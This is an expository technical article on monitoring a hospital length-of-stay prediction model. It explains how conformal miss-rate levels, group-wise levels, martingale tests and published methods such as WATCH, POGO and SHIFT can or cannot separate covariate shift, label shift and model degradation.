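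## Can the path tell covariate shift, label shift and a degrading model apart?

Covariate shift, label shift and a degrading model can all produce the same path of α_t, so the hospital can't choose its response to an alarm from the path alone. If more complicated patients are arriving, it may only need more data on them. If long stays have become more common, it can adjust the model for the new frequency. If the model itself has gone wrong, somebody has to repair or retrain it.

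### Three causes, one path

ACI's update uses the data only through err_t, which records whether the new score lies above a cut-off taken from the calibration scores. In *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) likewise formally define the task as one where the learner picks a threshold and then receives a score, leaving out the outcome itself.

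If the model, calibration set and starting level are fixed, the sequence of scores determines the whole path. If the cases are also independent, the probability of any given path depends only on the distribution of a single score. When two shifts give the scores the same new distribution, any given path has the same probability under both, so no test on the path can tell the shifts apart better than chance.

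Here is an invented example for the model that predicts length of stay. At the original cut-off, the sets miss 5% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones. Easy cases make up 80% of the total, so the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. It can rise to 15% in three ways:

- **Covariate shift.** The hard cases are patients with several chronic conditions, which the hospital knows at admission. Their share grows from 20% to 40%.
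- **Label shift.** The hard cases are long stays, which the hospital can identify only afterwards. Their share grows from 20% to 40%, but long-stay and short-stay patients each look the same at admission as before.
- **A degrading model.** The mix stays at 80 to 20, but a quarter of the easy patients start to score like hard ones, perhaps because a new treatment has changed how long they stay.

In all three cases, 60% of the scores follow the easy distribution and 40% the hard one, so the whole score distribution is the same, as well as the miss rate. If the errors are normal with a different spread in each group, the ideal level is about 0.06. With γ = 0.005, α_t settles near that level after about eight excess misses.

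A better statistic doesn't help tell the three cases apart. The misses at a frozen threshold, the sum of err_t − α_t, the threshold in conformal PID control and a betting martingale on these scores are all functions of the same score sequence.

Refitting the model can help tell the two cases apart, but only partly. A refitted model might learn the effect of the new treatment, while patients with several chronic conditions might stay hard to predict however much data it is trained on. The paths of α_t would then differ after the refit. But α_t also returns to α when new scores enter the calibration set, so a recovery is weak evidence that the change was one the model could learn.

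### Separate levels for outcomes and inputs

The misses are more informative when the hospital counts them separately for easy and hard patients. In the covariate-shift example, a frozen threshold still misses 5% of easy patients and 30% of hard ones. In the degrading-model example, it misses 11.25% of easy patients.

Keeping a separate level for each group turns this into a running signal. Each group has its own calibration scores and its own α_t, which changes only when an outcome from that group arrives. The groups can be outcome classes, such as short and long stays, or regions of the inputs, such as patients with and without several chronic conditions.

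For monitoring, the hospital can assign each case to its outcome class after discharge. It could also issue prediction sets by testing each candidate length of stay against the cut-off for the class that length falls in, although such a set might have a gap in the middle.

Under pure label shift, the cases within each outcome class look the same as before, so their scores keep the same distribution. The class levels therefore keep fluctuating around 0.10, and only the frequency of their updates changes. For the same reason, levels for input regions keep fluctuating around 0.10 under pure covariate shift, provided the mix of patients within each region doesn't change.

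In the covariate-shift example, both region levels stay near 0.10 while the overall level falls to 0.06. In the degrading-model example, the level for easy patients falls to about 0.04 and the level for hard patients doesn't change.

Suppose the hospital defines its regions by a blood marker that is positive in 70% of long-stay patients and 20% of short-stay ones, and the scores otherwise depend only on the length of stay. When label shift makes long stays more common overall, they become more common among both marker-positive and marker-negative patients. Both region levels fall to about 0.07, while the class levels stay at 0.10.

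Monitoring only the inputs provides further evidence without waiting for outcomes, but it can't replace outcomes. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that no rule without outcomes can find the right cut-off for every class if the shift can take any form.

The expected patterns, which follow from the definitions, are:

| Cause | Levels per outcome class | Levels per input region | Monitor of inputs |
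|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | usually move | flat if the regions are fine enough | alarm |
| Label shift | flat | usually move | usually an alarm |
| Changed relation between inputs and outcomes | usually move | move in the affected regions | quiet |
| Fault in a recorded input | usually move | usually move | alarm |

Label shift usually sets off the input monitor because the inputs carry information about the outcome. In the example, the share of patients with a positive marker rises from 30% to 40%. An input alarm therefore doesn't establish covariate shift.

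If regions are too coarse, covariate shift can look like a faulty input. Suppose the sets miss 5% of patients aged 65 to 80 and 15% of those over 80, and the hospital treats everyone over 65 as one region. If the share of patients over 80 in that region grows from half to four fifths, the region's miss rate rises from 10% to 13%. The region's level then falls and the input monitor fires, as would also happen with a faulty input.

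If the inputs almost determine the outcome, a change in the mix can leave both sets of levels flat while the overall level falls. Covariate shift and label shift then describe the same change, and the hospital has little need to choose between them. Simultaneous causes are a bigger problem. A pandemic can change who arrives, how often they deteriorate and how the disease looks, and then everything in the table moves.

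### What small groups cost

A group's level changes only when that group has a case. The table uses the earlier shift in the ideal level from 0.10 to 0.05, but within a single group. It assumes γ = 0.005, an alarm limit of 0.060 and 200 patients a day. The delays assume unlimited calibration data. The last column gives the uncertainty in the level's centre if the hospital has 1,000 calibration cases in total.

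| Group's share of patients | Patients until the level is halfway | Average delay of the alarm | Standard deviation of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 146 | 1.4 days | 0.009 |
| 20% | 730 | 7 days | 0.021 |
| 5% | 2,900 | 28 days | 0.042 |
| 1% | 14,600 | 140 days | 0.095 |

For the smallest groups, the uncertainty in the centre is larger than the shift. If the hospital has only 99 past cases, a 5% group has about five of them. No set for that group is finite until its level reaches 1/6, because the cut-off at any lower level would need a sixth score. The level therefore climbs from 0.10 for its first 133 updates, which looks like an improvement in the model.

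More calibration data would fix the centre of the observed miss rate's distribution, but the rate would still be noisy when there are few new outcomes. Bastani and colleagues note that even sets with exactly the right coverage probability would show a coverage error of order 1/√n over n cases. After 50 cases, the observed miss rate has a standard deviation of about four percentage points.

Pooling similar groups helps with both problems. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* cites work in which grouping related classes made the sets more efficient when each class had few examples. But pooling can also hide a change in one class from a monitor.

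If every patient belongs to exactly one group, each outcome updates only one level. With the same limit and plenty of calibration data, all the groups together give about as many false alarms as one overall level. Watching the overall, class and region levels side by side could triple the number, because each outcome updates three levels.

Small groups are still worth watching because an overall level can completely miss a failure in them. Bharti, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction*, point out that if a minority makes up a share α of the cases, a method can systematically fail to cover that group and still reach its overall coverage target. With α = 0.1, the prediction sets could miss the true outcome for every patient in a group that makes up a tenth of the ward.

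### Published methods for groups

Calibrating groups separately is an old idea outside the online setting. According to *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025), Mondrian conformal prediction divides all input-outcome pairs into disjoint cells, which can be outcome classes or input regions. The Kandinsky method extends this to overlapping groups.

Ramalingam and colleagues developed group-conditional ACI, an online version for overlapping groups. Each group i has a parameter θ_i, and the score threshold for a patient is the sum of the parameters of that patient's groups. After a miss, each of those parameters rises by η(1 − α), and after a hit each falls by ηα. If θ_i starts at zero, it always equals η times the excess misses in group i.

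That makes the parameters natural signals, although the paper uses them only for coverage. Suppose the groups are "all patients" and "cardiac patients", and only the cardiac patients' errors grow. Both parameters rise at first. The prediction sets for everyone else are then too large, so those patients have too few misses and the parameter for all patients falls back. In the end, the cardiac parameter accounts for the whole correction. An analyst who looks too early would think the problem affected everyone.

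Group-conditional ACI needs each case's group before it issues a prediction set, so it doesn't cover outcome classes. A monitor can group cases by outcome class once the outcomes are known. Bharti and colleagues explain that running a separate method for each overlapping group is impractical because a patient in several groups gets several intervals. But if the levels are only recorded for monitoring, nobody has to choose among them.

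The coverage guarantee is weak for small groups. With 10,000 cases, ten groups, scores between 0 and 1, a 10% target and η = 1, the bound that Ramalingam and colleagues prove allows an error of 6.3 percentage points for a group with half the cases and 63 points for a group with 5% of them. Coverage in their experiments was much better than the bound guarantees, because the parameters stayed small throughout. One experiment used 52,794 census records, first from California and then from Pennsylvania. The new method reached its target quickly, while MVP, the older method by Bastani and colleagues, didn't fully converge for some small groups.

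Bharti and colleagues propose POGO, a method with no step size that sets each group's parameter through a betting game. In the same example, its bound is 2.8 points for the large group and 11 for the small one.

In a simulation with 50 groups and 50,000 cases, the scores of one group with 5% of the cases suddenly rose by 0.6 a third of the way through. Group-conditional ACI with η = 0.01, which had worked well without the shift, now produced longer runs of consecutive misses, while POGO's runs stayed short. On real data for length of stay in intensive care, POGO's intervals were slightly shorter than its competitors', but its coverage was 1 to 2 points too low.

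POGO's parameters are harder to use as an alarm because they depend on accumulated betting wealth and don't convert into misses at a fixed rate. The hospital can still count each group's excess misses directly.

### Martingales for one kind of shift

Test martingales can also be designed not to react to label shift. *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) does this by comparing each new case only with earlier cases that have the same label. As long as the cases within each label are exchangeable, the resulting p-values are uniform, whatever the order of the labels. In handwritten English, for example, "u" almost always follows "q", but the examples of "u" may still be exchangeable.

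This martingale doesn't react to label shift. Vovk adds a second martingale that uses only the labels and the average score of each class. With independent random tie-breaking, the product of the two is also a valid test of exchangeability, so the total evidence splits exactly into a part from the labels and a part from changes within each class.

Vovk applied the pair to 9,298 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. An ordinary martingale had reached more than 10^18 on this data, and the label martingale ended above it, so label shift alone could explain the original result. The within-label martingale reached about 10^10, which is strong evidence that the way the digits looked also changed. It began to rise only in the last 2,007 digits, which were originally a separate test set.

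Nobody knows the true causes in this data set, so the split can't be checked. Vovk also reports that other scores often gave qualitatively different results, and that the betting settings were chosen because they had worked earlier on the same digits.

Vovk uses "concept shift" to mean a change in what cases with a given label look like. An influx of older patients would usually count as concept shift, because older patients differ from younger patients with the same outcome. The pair therefore separates label shift from everything else, but not covariate shift from a degrading model.

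*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) offers two alternative martingales, one computed from the inputs alone to detect covariate shift and one computed within each label to detect concept shift. A hospital could run both, and the first would serve as the input monitor from the table above. But both use distances between inputs rather than the errors of the hospital's model, so they could raise an alarm over a harmless change.

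### How WATCH assigns a cause

WATCH, by Prinster and colleagues, tries to avoid alarms for harmless covariate shift. It works as follows:

1. At first, it compares each new score with the calibration scores, giving them all equal weight, and bets on the resulting p-values.
2. A separate martingale bets only on the inputs.
3. When the input martingale passes a limit, WATCH freezes the calibration set and starts to reweight it. A classifier learns to distinguish old inputs from new ones, which gives an estimate of how much more common each kind of input has become.
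4. The main martingale continues with the weighted p-values. It has reason to grow only if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed or the weights are wrong.

If both martingales raise an alarm, WATCH attributes the problem to a covariate shift too extreme to correct. If only the main martingale does, WATCH diagnoses concept shift, by which Prinster and colleagues mean a change in the outcomes for given inputs.

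This works for two of the three causes in the earlier example. When patients with several chronic conditions rise from 20% to 40% of all patients, their calibration cases get a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 0.75. The weighted calibration set then matches the new patients, so the main martingale doesn't grow. When the new treatment changes some patients' stays, the inputs don't change, so the weights stay equal and the main martingale grows.

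WATCH's possible diagnoses don't include label shift. In the blood marker example, correct weights for the marker raise the expected miss rate at the old cut-off from 10% to only 11%, but the true rate is 15%. The main martingale will therefore grow, and WATCH will diagnose extreme covariate shift if the input martingale has also raised an alarm, or concept shift if it hasn't.

#### The experiments

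Prinster and colleagues first tested a harmless covariate shift using data from a medical expenditure survey, with 3,000 test cases and the shift after the 500th. The unadapted method's coverage rose after the shift, but an ordinary conformal martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed its intervals, kept coverage on target and raised no alarm on average over 200 runs.

On images with altered brightness, WATCH did not react to a mild change that set off the ordinary martingale. It reacted to a moderate change without reaching its alarm threshold, and raised an alarm when the change was severe and only 30% of the images were clean.

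They also measured the delay after a concept shift. The comparison methods, from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, monitor the miss rate directly. One pair caps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, and the other aims for an average of 20,000 steps before a false alarm.

| Data | WATCH, 1% cap | Miss rate, 1% cap | WATCH, run length 20,000 | Miss rate, run length 20,000 |
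|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 steps | 537 steps | 102 steps | 111 steps |
| Bike rentals | 190 steps | 603 steps | 156 steps | 154 steps |
| Superconductors | 173 steps | 803 steps | 143 steps | 193 steps |

Under the 1% cap, WATCH is three to five times as fast. With a guaranteed run length, the kind of limit an alarm on α_t would use, its advantage is small on the first data set and absent on the second. This suggests that hits and misses are enough to detect many concept shifts quickly, and that the main benefit of WATCH is its handling of covariate shift.

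The evidence for the diagnosis itself is weaker. On the medical data, the two martingales showed the expected patterns for a harmless covariate shift, an extreme one and a concept shift. But these paths are averages over 200 runs, so they don't show how often a single run would lead to the wrong diagnosis.

An input martingale that hasn't raised an alarm is also weak evidence that the inputs haven't changed, since it may just be slow. In the replay by Han and colleagues, WATCH usually raised an alarm before any reweighting could start. Its rule would apparently have classified these alarms as concept shifts, although the overlapping outcomes could have caused them.

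The theory behind WATCH has a related limit. Earlier versions of the paper claimed that the weighted p-values are independent under very general conditions. Prinster and colleagues later found a gap in the theory while reviewing it with the AI model Claude Opus 5, and confirmed it with a three-observation counterexample. The corrected theorem requires that a new case depend only on which cases came before it, not on their order. Their covariate-shift test meets this condition, but a stream in which each error depends on the last one generally doesn't.

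### Diagnosis by the first alarm

Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, put separate monitors on different parts of a system. Their main test case is a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. They expected a new airport to change both the images and the aircraft's deviations from the centreline, and a degraded camera to change the images but not the deviations.

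Each monitor trains a neural network to predict which of two samples is more recent. Without a shift, the predictions are right half the time. A right prediction multiplies the martingale by 1.46, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. The alarm limit is 100, so the monitor needs at least 13 samples to raise an alarm, even if every prediction is right.

Over 100 runs, the image monitor detected added noise after 14.9 samples on average, and the deviation monitor detected a new airport after 21.7. Conformal martingales of the kind Vovk described took 38.1 and 62.8 samples, respectively. None of the monitors raised a false alarm.

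The correct diagnosis mattered a great deal for the repair. The model's mean squared error was 0.17 before either shift:

| Shift | No repair | General retraining | Repair for the other cause | Correct repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy camera | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

Replacing the camera did almost nothing for the new airport, and general retraining fixed less than two thirds of either problem.

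However, the monitors didn't separate the causes as cleanly as planned. Both eventually fired after either shift, so Hindy and colleagues identified the cause by which monitor fired first. In a later experiment, the first alarm indicated the correct cause every time. The image monitor detected the noisy camera after 15.5 samples and the deviation monitor after 26.2. For the new airport, the image monitor took 22.7 samples and the deviation monitor took 16.4.

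That rule works only for causes that someone has anticipated. When Hindy and colleagues changed the brightness of the images, a monitor built for brightness fired first in 89% of runs. Without it, the image monitor would usually have fired first, at 23.0 samples compared with 28.8, and an operator following the rule would have replaced a working camera.

The order of the first alarms would be harder to interpret in the hospital because it would partly reflect group size. The level for a group that makes up 5% of patients takes 20 times as long as the overall level to receive the same number of outcomes. Hindy and colleagues also say that the shifts they studied don't fit neatly into the categories of covariate, label and concept shift.

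### Dividing the extra misses between causes

Once an alarm has fired, the hospital can compare stored cases from before and after the change. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from a standard formula for this. Let Z_0(x) be the average loss before the change for patients with inputs x, and Z_1(x) the average loss afterwards. Writing E_0 and E_1 for averages over the old and new patients, the total increase is

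(E_1[Z_0] − E_0[Z_0]) + E_1[Z_1 − Z_0].

The bracketed term is the increase the hospital would see if only the mix of patients had changed. The remaining term comes from changed outcomes for the same kind of patient.

If the loss is a miss at the frozen threshold, the formula separates two of the three causes in the running example. The miss rate rises by five percentage points in each case. The formula assigns all five points to the mix of patients when the cause is more patients with several chronic conditions, and to changed outcomes when the cause is the new treatment.

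How label shift divides between the two terms depends on how well the inputs predict the outcome. With the blood marker, about one point comes from the mix of patients and four from changed outcomes. The mix would account for all five points if the marker identified every long stay, and for none if the marker were unrelated to the length of stay. A large term for changed outcomes therefore does not prove that the model has degraded. The hospital should first check whether the miss rate within each outcome class has stayed the same.

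A small drop in average accuracy can also hide a large drop in one subgroup. Singh and colleagues give the example of a readmission model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. Their method, SHIFT, looks for any subgroup above a chosen size whose loss has grown by more than a chosen tolerance, and tests separately for covariate shift and for changed outcomes.

If SHIFT finds one, it tests whether a change in only a few variables could explain the loss. It keeps every candidate explanation that the test fails to reject, so a small sample will tend to leave many. Singh and colleagues rely on a human expert to check which ones are real causes. Unlike some earlier methods, SHIFT doesn't require a known causal graph of the variables.

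The comparison needs a date to separate the old cases from the new ones, and the path of α_t can help find it. The point where α_t starts to fall is a better guess than the alarm date, which is about 280 steps after the change in the earlier example with γ = 0.005. Using the alarm date would put the shifted cases from those steps into the "before" sample and make the change look smaller than it was.
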